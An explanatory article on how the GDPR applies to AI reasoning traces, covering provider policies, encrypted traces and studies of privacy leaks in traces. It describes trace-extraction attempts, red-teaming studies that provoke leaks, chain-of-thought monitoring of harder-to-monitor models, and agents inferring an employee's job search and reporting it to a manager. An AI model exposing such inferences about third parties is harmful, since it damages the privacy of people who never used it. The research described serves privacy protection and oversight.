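# Data protection law and the stored reasoning of AI models

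## What is a model's stored reasoning, and what does data protection law regulate?

Many AI language models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace may contain a plan, a restatement of the question, trial calculations, guesses and revisions. When the question concerns a person, the trace often contains information about that person. The company that runs the model (the provider) could discard the trace as soon as the model has answered, but it may instead keep it for a time, send a copy to a customer, or show the user some version of it.

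In Europe, the main law on information about people is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It is older than any commercial reasoning model and has no rule written for reasoning traces, so only its general rules can apply to them.

### How a reasoning trace arises

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. The model can therefore use what it has already written as working notes. For example, it can use a sum from line three when it reaches line ten. In 2022, researchers found that the simple prompt "Let's think step by step" could make models write such notes, and that their answers improved. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write long notes without being prompted.

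The Chinese company DeepSeek described one form of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers used a template that instructed the model to put its reasoning between two "think" markers and its answer after them. For an early version, R1-Zero, they rewarded only a correct final answer and the right format, and deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the reasoning traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as the model began to check its work and try alternatives. The released model, R1, went through further rounds, in which one scoring model rated the helpfulness of the final answer alone and another rated the harmfulness of both the reasoning and the answer. The developers therefore exercised some control over the reasoning, but less than over the answer.

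OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In one sample in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model generated were reasoning. Much of the reasoning text repeats what the user supplied. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide to the Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches and abandons those that fail. A detail about a patient or a colleague can therefore appear in the prompt and again in the trace before the model has inferred anything.

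Agents produce much more reasoning. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database, and lets work through many steps. The model writes a request to a tool, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues. Current models can reason between tool calls, so a task with forty calls may leave forty stretches of reasoning, each about newly retrieved material. That material is often about people. In its documentation on data retrieval, OpenAI names Salesforce for customer data and Zendesk for support data as typical places where organisations keep information a model might retrieve. The customers in those records may never have used the model.

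### One request and its copies

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to propose new interview dates for an applicant who has postponed twice. The agent searches the company's mailbox and finds a message that mentions hospital appointments on Thursdays. The agent writes in its trace that she is probably having treatment for a serious illness. Its answer lists three dates, none of them a Thursday, and does not mention her health.

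The sentence exists first in the model's working memory, which consists of the context window (the text from which the model generates its next token) and numerical data that the servers compute from that text. Providers cache some of this data to avoid computing it again. Anthropic caches reasoning along with tool results while an agent is working, and on its newer models reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context by default. DeepSeek's first reasoning service, by contrast, required customers to remove old traces and returned an error if a request included one, according to its guide. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data on its machines for up to 24 hours, according to its documentation on data controls.

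OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days, and longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. OpenAI says these logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers, but it is unclear from this wording whether they include the raw trace, meaning the trace exactly as the model wrote it. Separately, OpenAI's main interface for developers stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer switches storage off.

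Another copy of the reasoning may go to the customer's own software. An agent that pauses for a tool result needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and a provider that does not want to reveal the raw trace can send it out encrypted and decrypt it when it comes back. Anthropic does this with every block of reasoning. OpenAI offers it to customers who have turned storage off or who have zero data retention, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not keep prompts and outputs after answering. The guess about the applicant's health may therefore be stored on her prospective employer's servers for as long as the employer keeps the conversation, in a form the employer cannot read. If the agent's next query to an external service contains a conclusion from the trace, that service also receives the conclusion and keeps it under its own retention policy.

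How much of the reasoning the recruiter sees depends on the provider and the settings. The recruiter may see none of it, or may see a reasoning summary, which is a shorter, readable account of the raw trace. At Anthropic, a different model from the one that answers writes the summary, so a second system processes the sentence about the illness. According to the guide to its first reasoning service, DeepSeek returned the raw trace as ordinary text alongside the answer, so the recruiter's software could display or save the trace.

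Safety classifiers scan traffic for misuse, and people may read some of the content they flag. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from customers who have it, for particular models and on written notice, where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then retain flagged content and have people review it.

Finally, a trace can end up in a training set. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its developer interface unless the customer opts in, but anyone else who receives readable traces can use them for distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Few requests will leave a copy at every one of these points, but several organisations can hold copies of a sentence that nobody has requested or read.

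### Hidden and displayed reasoning

Who may see a trace became a practical question on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its model o1. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it would show users a model-generated summary instead of the raw trace. It named user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as factors in the decision.

The monitoring argument recurs throughout the later debate. If a trace is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer, a company can search it for signs of problems such as the model manipulating the user. OpenAI held that this works only if the model can express its reasoning unaltered, so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users this untrained text, so it gave them a summary instead. OpenAI conceded that the decision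 had disadvantages. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called the loss of transparency "a big step backwards" and took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies training on its model's reasoning.

DeepSeek displayed the reasoning steps in a preview of R1, and the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* contrasted this with o1. With the full release on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) published the model itself under a permissive licence and allowed customers to train other models on its outputs. In its guide, DeepSeek told developers they could view, display and distil the trace. Two models of similar ability had thus come out within about four months with opposite policies on the trace. Neither company's announcement discussed the trace as a source of information about people.

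That omission mattered less when the typical task was a mathematics problem, before agents began to reason over mail, files and business records. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, studied reasoning models acting as personal agents and found that their traces frequently contained sensitive user data. More reasoning made the final answers more cautious, but the traces leaked more. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem with records about third parties. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. These tests were designed to provoke leaks, so the figures don't show how often leaks happen in ordinary use, but they do show that the applicant's case is realistic.

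### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR covers the processing of personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is called the data subject, and here she is the applicant, although she has never used the model. Whether a guess in a trace meets the definition is a separate question. Processing is also a broad term, which includes collecting, storing, consulting, altering, disclosing and erasing data. If a trace contains personal data, generating, summarising, encrypting and deleting the trace all count as processing.

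Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, under a contract and on documented instructions. The recruiter's employer looks like a controller and the provider like its processor, at least while the provider is only answering the request. But a processor that starts to decide the purposes of processing becomes a controller for that processing, so the provider's role is harder to classify when it keeps its own safety logs. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people inside it. A private person who asks a chatbot about a friend falls under an exemption for purely personal or household activity, but the exemption doesn't cover the company running the chatbot.

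Article 5 contains the principles that a controller has to follow. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* counts seven:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest, and must be fair and open about what it does.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for specified purposes and does not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
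- Data minimisation: it processes only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: it takes every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong.
- Storage limitation: it keeps data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it guards data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it is responsible for complying with the other six and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

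Stricter rules apply to special category data, which includes data revealing a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing this data unless a listed exception applies, the best known being explicit consent. The sentence about the applicant's illness may fall into this category.

Data subjects have rights against a controller. The applicant can ask whether the employer is processing data about her and obtain a copy of it (Article 15, the right of access). She can have inaccurate data corrected, and she can have data erased on certain grounds, for instance that the controller no longer needs it. She can have the use of data restricted while its accuracy is in dispute. She can object to processing that rests on a legitimate interest. With some exceptions, she also has a right not to be subject to a decision that is made solely by a machine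 and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Her right to take her data to another service covers only data she provided, so it does not cover the guess. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex. It must also give some information without being asked, in many cases even when it obtained the data from someone other than the data subject.

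Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that hears complaints, investigates and can impose fines. For the more serious infringements, fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to a national court. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings bind them. The national authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidelines that influence regulators but do not bind the courts.

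The law's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. By February 2026 a leaked draft from the member states had dropped it, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed negotiating position on 21 October, and that position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and the 2016 wording applies until they produce a law.

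### Exposure and concealment

If the recruiter's software displays the raw trace, the recruiter learns of the applicant's suspected illness, which the answer had left out. If the provider stores the trace, its staff, an intruder or a litigant might read about the suspicion later. The applicant's interest in privacy is a reason not to display the trace and to delete it early.

Suppose she does not get the job and believes the employer held her health against her. The trace may be the only record that the system made a guess about her health. If the trace is hidden, she cannot see or dispute the guess, and once it is deleted, a regulator cannot examine it either. Even a complete trace might mislead her, because it may not be faithful, but she would still have more information than she would without it.

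A provider may regard its model's reasoning as a trade secret, and a trace about one person may contain details about another. On access requests in general, the EDPB's *Right of access* (2025) accepts both as possible reasons to redact, but not to withhold everything, and says people should receive "the actual data, not just summaries". Safety teams want the raw trace kept and left unedited. Training models to leave people out of their reasoning could avoid these conflicts, but a rule against naming people would be another policy trained into the trace, which OpenAI argued against in 2024.

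## What do AI companies show, summarise and hide?

By late 2026, the large providers that keep their models private had converged on roughly the policy OpenAI announced for o1 in 2024. They withhold the raw trace and offer, at most, a summary. Two of them had started out more open. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Elon Musk's company xAI changed course too. In April 2025 customers could read the raw traces of its model Grok 3 Mini, according to Box's *xai grok 3 mini beta model card*. The August 2026 documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes current Grok models as returning only a summary. (Musk has since folded xAI into SpaceX, and in October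 2026 he announced that this AI business would take the name SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.)

A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't withhold the trace in this way. Anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 on their own machines can read, save or delete the trace it generates. If the recruiter's employer did this, it would hold the guess about the applicant's health as plain text, and no other company would need to hold a copy.

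### Programming interfaces

Businesses mostly use a provider's model through a programming interface, or API. Their software sends a request and receives structured data, with the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. The table shows what the reasoning field contains, according to the current guides from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's *Gemini thinking* (May 2026) and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (November 2026). It also includes DeepSeek's first reasoning service for comparison.

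| Provider and models | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | No | Yes, but off by default on newer models | With every block of reasoning |
| OpenAI, GPT | No | Only if the customer asks for it | By default, when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | Only if the customer asks for it | With every block of reasoning |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | No | Yes | With every response on its main interface |
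| DeepSeek, R1 at launch | Yes, as ordinary text | None | None |

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. None of its display settings returns the raw trace. Developers can choose a summary or an empty field. A third setting, still in testing, leaves the reasoning blank but returns the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls for the person watching. The empty field is the default on the Claude 5 models and a few slightly earlier ones. Anthropic says its main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

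A developer might try to get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that on six recent models the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". However, customers have had at least one way to get the original text. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* still invited customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact the sales team.

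A summary is also new text, which can introduce mistakes. At Anthropic, the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary written by the summarising model, so it can't correct them. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the key ideas, but it's hard to predict whether those would include the applicant's suspected illness. The summarising model might drop the illness because it is incidental to finding three interview dates, or keep it because it is the reason the agent avoided Thursdays. The published descriptions of summaries don't mention any rule for information about people.

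Readers can easily mistake a summary for the trace itself. OpenAI illustrates its summary feature with the question "What is the capital of France?". The model answers in one sentence, but the summary is four sentences long, mostly in the first person, and includes a thought about adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. A recruiter who read a similar summary about an applicant could reasonably believe she was reading the trace.

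### Consumer apps and their exports

In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the provider makes the choices that a developer would otherwise make. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that ChatGPT shows only a summary of its reasoning. (He is not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*.) Anthropic tells users of its chat and coding products that they don't need to manage the reasoning, because its *Preserved thinking* rules apply to developers' own software and its products handle the details.

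Many people use a model in a third setting, inside a product that another business has built on the API. The provider decides what reasoning to release, and the software maker decides how much of that to show the recruiter. If the maker uses a recent Claude model and leaves the display setting at its default, the recruiter sees no reasoning, even though nobody at the software company decided to hide it.

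Consumer services commonly let people download an archive of their account. It is still unclear whether that archive contains raw traces, summaries or neither, because the companies' guides to reasoning cover the API and not the download. Raw traces seem unlikely, since these companies carefully withhold them from paying developers. Summaries are more plausible, because the user has already seen them on screen. Users can check their own archives, but a missing trace wouldn't prove that the provider has no copy. The right of access may cover more than the company chose to include in the download.

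### How the encrypted trace works

A language model does not remember one request when it receives the next, so someone has to supply the earlier conversation each time. That includes the agent's earlier reasoning, which the provider can send out and take back in encrypted form. In the recruiter's case the exchange would run like this:

1. The recruiter's software sends the request. The model reasons about it and asks for a search of the mailbox.
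2. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a key that it keeps, and returns the result as a long string of characters alongside the search request.
3. The software runs the search and saves the string with the rest of the conversation.
4. The software sends everything back, including the search results and the unchanged string.
5. The provider checks the string, decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the model's context. The model continues from there.

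The companies use different names for the string. Anthropic and Google call it a signature, although it contains the reasoning as well as proving where the reasoning came from. Matthew Green concluded from the string's behaviour that it is produced by authenticated encryption, which conceals a text and reveals any change to it. When he altered a string, the provider's server rejected it. On Anthropic's newer models, the server also checks that the string is returned with the same conversation that preceded it.

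Customers receive the encrypted reasoning even when they receive no summary. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* requires developers who use Gemini 3 models to send it back even at the lowest reasoning setting. A business that has never requested or displayed any reasoning may therefore have thousands of encrypted traces in its conversation database.

A provider that stores the conversation has less need to give customers an encrypted reasoning trace. OpenAI's customers can send the identifier of the previous response instead, and Google recommends a similar mode in which its server manages the reasoning. The encrypted trace suits customers who don't want the provider to store the conversation, because they keep the trace in their own database and the provider needs to keep only the key.

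But a provider may send the encrypted string and still keep its own copy of the trace. SpaceXSI sends a string with every Grok 4.7 response by default and says it can still store the trace on its servers. Anthropic's *Release notes* for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also return encrypted traces, require 30 days' retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise.

The string can also stay in storage after it stops being useful, because encrypted reasoning works only with certain models. OpenAI removes it from the request when a customer switches to a different model family or to a less capable model, and only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read the traces those two models produce. After a switch, the old strings stay in the customer's database until someone deletes them, even though the new model may be unable to use them. The database could therefore still hold a guess about the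 applicant's health that no longer serves any purpose.

### Why companies hide the raw trace

The reason providers now stress most for hiding reasoning is to prevent copying. OpenAI removes reasoning that customers carry between models or organisations, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Anthropic describes distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that a model trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This helps explain the brief remark in Anthropic's developer guide that summaries prevent misuse.

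Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to hide a model's reasoning, so the decision to hide it doesn't show which matters more. The safety benefit is limited because DeepSeek permits others to train on its model's reasoning, which already gives would-be copiers a lawful supply of readable traces. Hiding the traces of Claude or GPT therefore protects only the capabilities that open models lack.

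Another reason, which OpenAI gave for o1, is that raw reasoning may contain material the provider would not put in an answer. Anthropic generally showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and encrypted only the passages that its safety systems had flagged, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. AWS suggested that developers tell their users that some reasoning had been "automatically encrypted for safety reasons". Users would learn from such a notice that hidden text exists, but not that it might be about them.

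According to the monitoring argument from 2024, a provider that hides the trace has less reason to train it to look acceptable. Hiding the trace doesn't guarantee that it will be useful, however. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the model, released in September, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought. Displaying the trace might have made this worse, so the argument still holds, but it justifies less secrecy as monitoring becomes less informative.

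Anthropic now also cites privacy as a reason to stop other accounts from using the encrypted reasoning in a leaked or shared record. It tells developers, "Thinking blocks can contain private information." Developers can't see that information when they inspect a conversation record. The concern about leaks to outsiders is reasonable, but addressing it doesn't help a person find out what the model wrote about her, and encryption makes that harder.

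### Objections from developers and auditors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers for a model's full reasoning, even when they return only a summary or nothing. Anthropic warns that the number of tokens billed will not match the visible text. The companies report the number of reasoning tokens, so developers can see how much reasoning they are paying for, but without the full text they can't judge whether it was useful.

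Summaries can also fail. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that concise summaries had started to come back empty, and another participant reproduced the fault on several GPT-5 models. A business that relied on these summaries to record how an agent worked would have had gaps in its records, perhaps without noticing.

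Customers may also have to verify their organisation to get a summary from OpenAI's latest models, which OpenAI says is meant to ensure safe deployment. A participant in another forum thread, *Reasoning no longer available in API responses?*, called the identity check an intrusion. A developer may therefore have to hand over their own personal data to see what a model has written about other people.

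In July 2025 a developer complained, under the title *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, that OpenAI would not supply an encrypted copy of reasoning it had stored. This made it difficult to move a conversation between projects or resume it after 30 days. OpenAI's answer, in effect, is that a customer can continue a stored conversation by referring to it. This works only while OpenAI still has the conversation, so the customer depends on OpenAI's storage.

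Suppose the employer hires an auditor to find out whether its scheduling agent treats people with health conditions worse than others. The auditor can run test cases and compare the answers, which may be enough to detect a difference. She would want the agent's reasoning to find the cause, but she would have only summaries written by another model, with no original to check them against.

The original trace may be unfaithful and so might mislead the auditor too, but a summary of an unfaithful trace has the same defect and adds the summariser's errors. The provider may monitor the raw traces itself, and do it well, but the auditor would have to take its word for that. The provider is also looking for misuse and dangerous behaviour more than for unfair treatment of one employer's applicants.

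A provider could answer much of the objection by letting a vetted auditor read selected raw traces under a duty of confidence, without publishing anything a competitor could train on. Anthropic's offer to discuss full reasoning with some customers suggests that the obstacles are not mainly technical. The auditor would be one more person reading about the applicant's health, so there would still need to be limits on which traces she reads and how long she keeps them.

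### The duty to keep traces secure

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to protect personal data with technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe any harm to people would be. The article's examples of suitable measures include encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It does not require any particular technique or perfect security.

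The first difficulty for the recruiter's employer is assessing the risk. A trace about a suspected illness needs much more protection than one about time zones, but the employer can't read the strings to tell them apart. The cautious course is to treat every string as if it contained the most sensitive material the agent could reach. In this example, the agent could reach the whole mailbox.

Encryption reduces the risk, because someone who steals the employer's database can't read the reasoning without the provider's key. It doesn't protect against an intruder who obtains the key from the provider, or against the provider's staff if they have access to it. Providers designed the system chiefly to stop customers and competitors from reading the reasoning, so how well it protects the people described in the traces depends on details that customers can't easily check.

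In May 2026 Matthew Green reported that content from an encrypted trace had appeared in a different account's session. Most of his attempts produced nothing visible, and he did not present the result as dramatic. He still urged OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their key management so that encrypted reasoning would work only in the session and account it came from. By his account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce his findings, while Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful.

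Both companies have since described tighter controls. OpenAI now removes reasoning that comes from another organisation, and from GPT-6.2 onwards it also removes reasoning when the customer's label for the end user has changed. Anthropic allows only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, to use it on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Its list does not include Claude Opus 5.5. Because Article 32 refers to the state of the art, these measures may also affect what regulators expect of other providers. A provider that lets encrypted reasoning work in any account will find it harder to call this practice appropriate once its competitors have stopped.

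The strength of the encryption also matters after a theft. A controller must normally report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, unless encryption has made the data unintelligible to whoever obtained it. The employer could rely on that exception for the stolen strings only if it knew the thief could not get them decrypted. Only the provider can establish that, so a careful employer would ask before signing the contract.

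## How much personal information gets into reasoning, and can it be kept out?

The harm a stolen or misused trace can do depends on the personal information it contains. Providers of private models withhold their raw traces, so outside researchers mainly test open models. They put details of invented people into a prompt and search the reasoning for those details. The results vary widely with the model and the definition of a leak.

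### Details copied from the prompt

*Leaky Thoughts*, by Green and colleagues, tested 13 models, eight of them reasoning models. In the main test, each model acted as a personal assistant to an invented user. There were 20 user profiles with 26 details each, including age, medication, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment. This made 4,160 prompts, each asking the assistant to share one detail. The right response depended on the task, since a doctor may need to know the user's age but a restaurant normally doesn't. The researchers also told the reasoning models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning.

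To find leaks, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o mini, extract the personal details from each trace and answer, then compared those details with the profile. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and six of the eight reasoning models were close to 50%. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer. The answers usually revealed less. DeepSeek-R1 leaked nothing inappropriate in 95% of its answers, although 49% of its traces contained a real detail. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the count for traces includes details that the assistant was allowed to share.

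The researchers read 100 of the leaking traces. In about three quarters of them, the model had simply written down the personal detail. When asked for the user's age, for example, it stated the age and then considered whether to share it. Leaks in answers had different causes, most often a misjudgement of what the task required. Better judgement about what to share might therefore improve a model's answers without reducing leaks in its traces.

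Hiding or encrypting the trace doesn't protect these details once the model has put them in its answer. The reasoning models continued reasoning inside the answer in 5.55% of cases on average. When the researchers added a short instruction to the prompt asking the model to repeat its reasoning, in 24.7% of cases this revealed at least one detail that a similar attack on the model's instructions had not.

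### The effect of longer reasoning

Green and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning in three models by setting a token limit. When a model tried to stop before the limit, they replaced its end marker with a phrase such as "But, wait", and when it reached the limit, they made it answer. As the limit rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without an inappropriate leak rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, and the share of reasoning traces containing a private detail rose by 12.35 points.

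The researchers' explanation is that a model that keeps reconsidering becomes less willing to share anything. Two of the three models also withheld more of the details they should have shared, so the extra reasoning seems to have made them more reluctant in general without improving their judgement. But the model reconsiders a detail by writing about it, which gives it more chances to include the detail in its reasoning. A trace counts as leaking once a single detail appears, so longer traces would tend to leak more often even if the model's habits stayed the same. The inserted phrases are also artificial, and a model that reasons at length without them may behave differently.

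Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared models with and without reasoning. They tested Claude Opus, OpenAI's o3 and four open models (Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Mixtral) on 11 kinds of personal information, which they sorted into three groups by risk:

- Mild: name, sex, job title and company name.
- Medium: date of birth, phone number, email address, IP address and MAC address (a device's hardware number).
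- High: credit card number and social security number.

In each test, the researchers gave a model one invented detail and then asked for it. They ran 100 tests for each model and kind of information, and counted a leak if the detail reappeared in the reasoning or the answer. The average leakage rate was 52.3% without reasoning and 86.3% with it. Llama repeated email addresses in 1% of tests without reasoning and in all of them with it. The models leaked high-risk numbers less often, but did not protect them reliably. Claude Opus never repeated a credit card number, but its leakage rate for social security numbers rose from zero without reasoning to 51% with it.

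Reasoning may not explain the whole increase. The prompt for step-by-step reasoning also instructed the model to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a final answer, which is a stronger request for the detail. Also, a user who asks for their own email address may not consider the reply a leak.

In a further experiment, the researchers limited five of the models to 0, 138, 345, 690 and 1,035 reasoning tokens. They excluded Claude Opus because its minimum was 1,024. Overall leakage rose at every step, from 38.9% to 67.3%, but the whole increase after 138 tokens came from o3, whose short responses often broke off before it had finished reasoning. Leakage across the other four models rose from 48% without reasoning to 72% at 138 tokens, then stayed at about 70%. In this test, leakage depended more on whether a model reasoned than on how long it reasoned.

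### Conclusions the model draws itself

The agent's guess about the applicant's illness is a different kind of information, because nobody supplied it. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied such conclusions in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*. In their example, an employee asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list shows that the guest recruits for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. No single source reveals that the employee may be looking for another job, but the agent infers this by combining them and includes it in a report to the employee's manager.

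The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks that each made a sensitive conclusion possible but didn't require it. They ran four models with reasoning switched on, and AI judges decided whether each trace and answer stated or clearly implied the conclusion. It appeared in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of answers. In 11% of cases it appeared only in the trace and in another 10% only in the answer, so a search of the traces alone would have missed some leaks. Google doesn't return Gemini's raw reasoning, so the figure for the Gemini model, 67.7% of traces, probably describes summaries.

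The same four models leaked the conclusion in 89.4% of answers when reasoning was switched off. This fits Green and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes answers somewhat more cautious. In the baseline runs, which tested six models without reasoning, leakage rose with the number of sources the agent had to combine, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five.

Reasoning can also help a model work out facts from a record without quoting it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* includes questions such as whether another person has a mental-health diagnosis. To rule out lucky guesses, the study used pairs of records that differed only in the relevant fact. Qwen3 8B got both versions right in 19% of pairs without reasoning and 75% with it. A refusal could also hint at the answer. After checking the diagnosis in its reasoning, the larger Qwen3 32B declined to answer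 for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one.

### Limits of the tests

Almost all of these tests used invented records and tasks designed to provoke leaks, so the percentages are better for comparing models and remedies than for predicting how often ordinary traces leak. The rate might be much lower for an agent that writes code and higher for one that reads email.

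Many of the models are also old or small by late 2026 standards. Qiao and colleagues tested more recent ones but left GPT-5.4 out of the trace comparison because no trace was available. None of these studies measured the raw traces of the latest private models, which many businesses use.

Counting copied details misses private facts that a model infers. Ahrend and colleagues counted only exact repetition, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. The main test in *Leaky Thoughts* required an extracted detail to match the profile exactly. If the applicant's message mentions hospital appointments and the trace mentions a serious illness, neither method would count the guess. *InferPriv* (2026) uses an approach that could be adapted to traces. A second model reads an outgoing message and makes up to three guesses at a private fact that the message doesn't state. Guessing that the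 writer is unavailable at certain times doesn't count, but guessing the private reason does.

### Ways to keep details out

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to leave personal details out of its reasoning. Most of the open models tested in *Leaky Thoughts* did not follow this instruction. In the *Red-Teaming* study, a similar instruction did not significantly reduce the rate of replies that leaked only in the reasoning, which rose from 13% to 17% for one model. But *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts worked best on the most capable models, while weaker ones needed further training. The older results may therefore understate how well such instructions work on current models.

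In Qiao and colleagues' tests with reasoning on, the most effective instruction told the model to include only what the task required. It reduced leakage in answers from 81.4% to 69.8%, while task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%.

Other remedies change the trace, the model's input, where the model runs, or the model itself. The table compares their drawbacks.

| Remedy | Cost in usefulness | Effect on audits |
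|---|---|---|
| Filtering the trace | Low if only stored copies change, higher if the model answers from the filtered text | The auditor sees an edited record |
| Replacing names beforehand | Severe on some tasks that combine sources | The trace stays as written, and whoever holds the key can restore the names |
| Reasoning on the user's device | Depends on how capable a model the device can run | The owner can read the trace, but the provider can't monitor it |
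| Training the model | Maths accuracy fell by 14 to 19 points in one study | Nobody edits the trace, but training may have changed what the model writes down |

### Filtering the trace

Ahrend and colleagues tested five filters on the output of their six models. One matched simple patterns, such as the "@" in an email address. Two others were a small statistical classifier and GLiNER2, a compact model that finds names and similar items in text. The last two were general language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus, used as judges.

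A filter can fail by missing leaks or by raising false alarms. The researchers combined both kinds of error in a standard score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. They then calculated a risk-weighted average, in which mild information has a weight of 1, medium 3 and high 9:

risk-weighted F1 = sum of (weight × F1) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a filter scores 0.9 on names, 0.8 on phone numbers and 0.2 on credit card numbers. Its ordinary average is 0.63, but its risk-weighted score is (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2) ÷ 13, or 0.39. Swapping the scores for names and credit card numbers would leave the ordinary average at 0.63 but raise the risk-weighted score to 0.82.

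| Filter | Share of leaks caught | Ordinary average F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Statistical classifier | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at catching the most dangerous ones. The best filter also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus had a risk-weighted score above 0.99 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1. Simple patterns did best on DeepSeek-R1's text, with a score of 0.64. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts details into contexts that are harder for filters to recognise.

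The weights reflect a judgement about harm, and another organisation could choose different ones. With all 11 categories included, credit card and social security numbers make up nearly half the total weight. There is no health category, so a filter could get a perfect score and still miss the guess about the applicant's illness.

Green and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, replaced every private detail they detected with a placeholder, and then had the model answer from the edited trace. On average, the answers became 3.13 points more private and 8.13 points less useful. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, privacy didn't improve, because these models tended to take the details from the original prompt instead.

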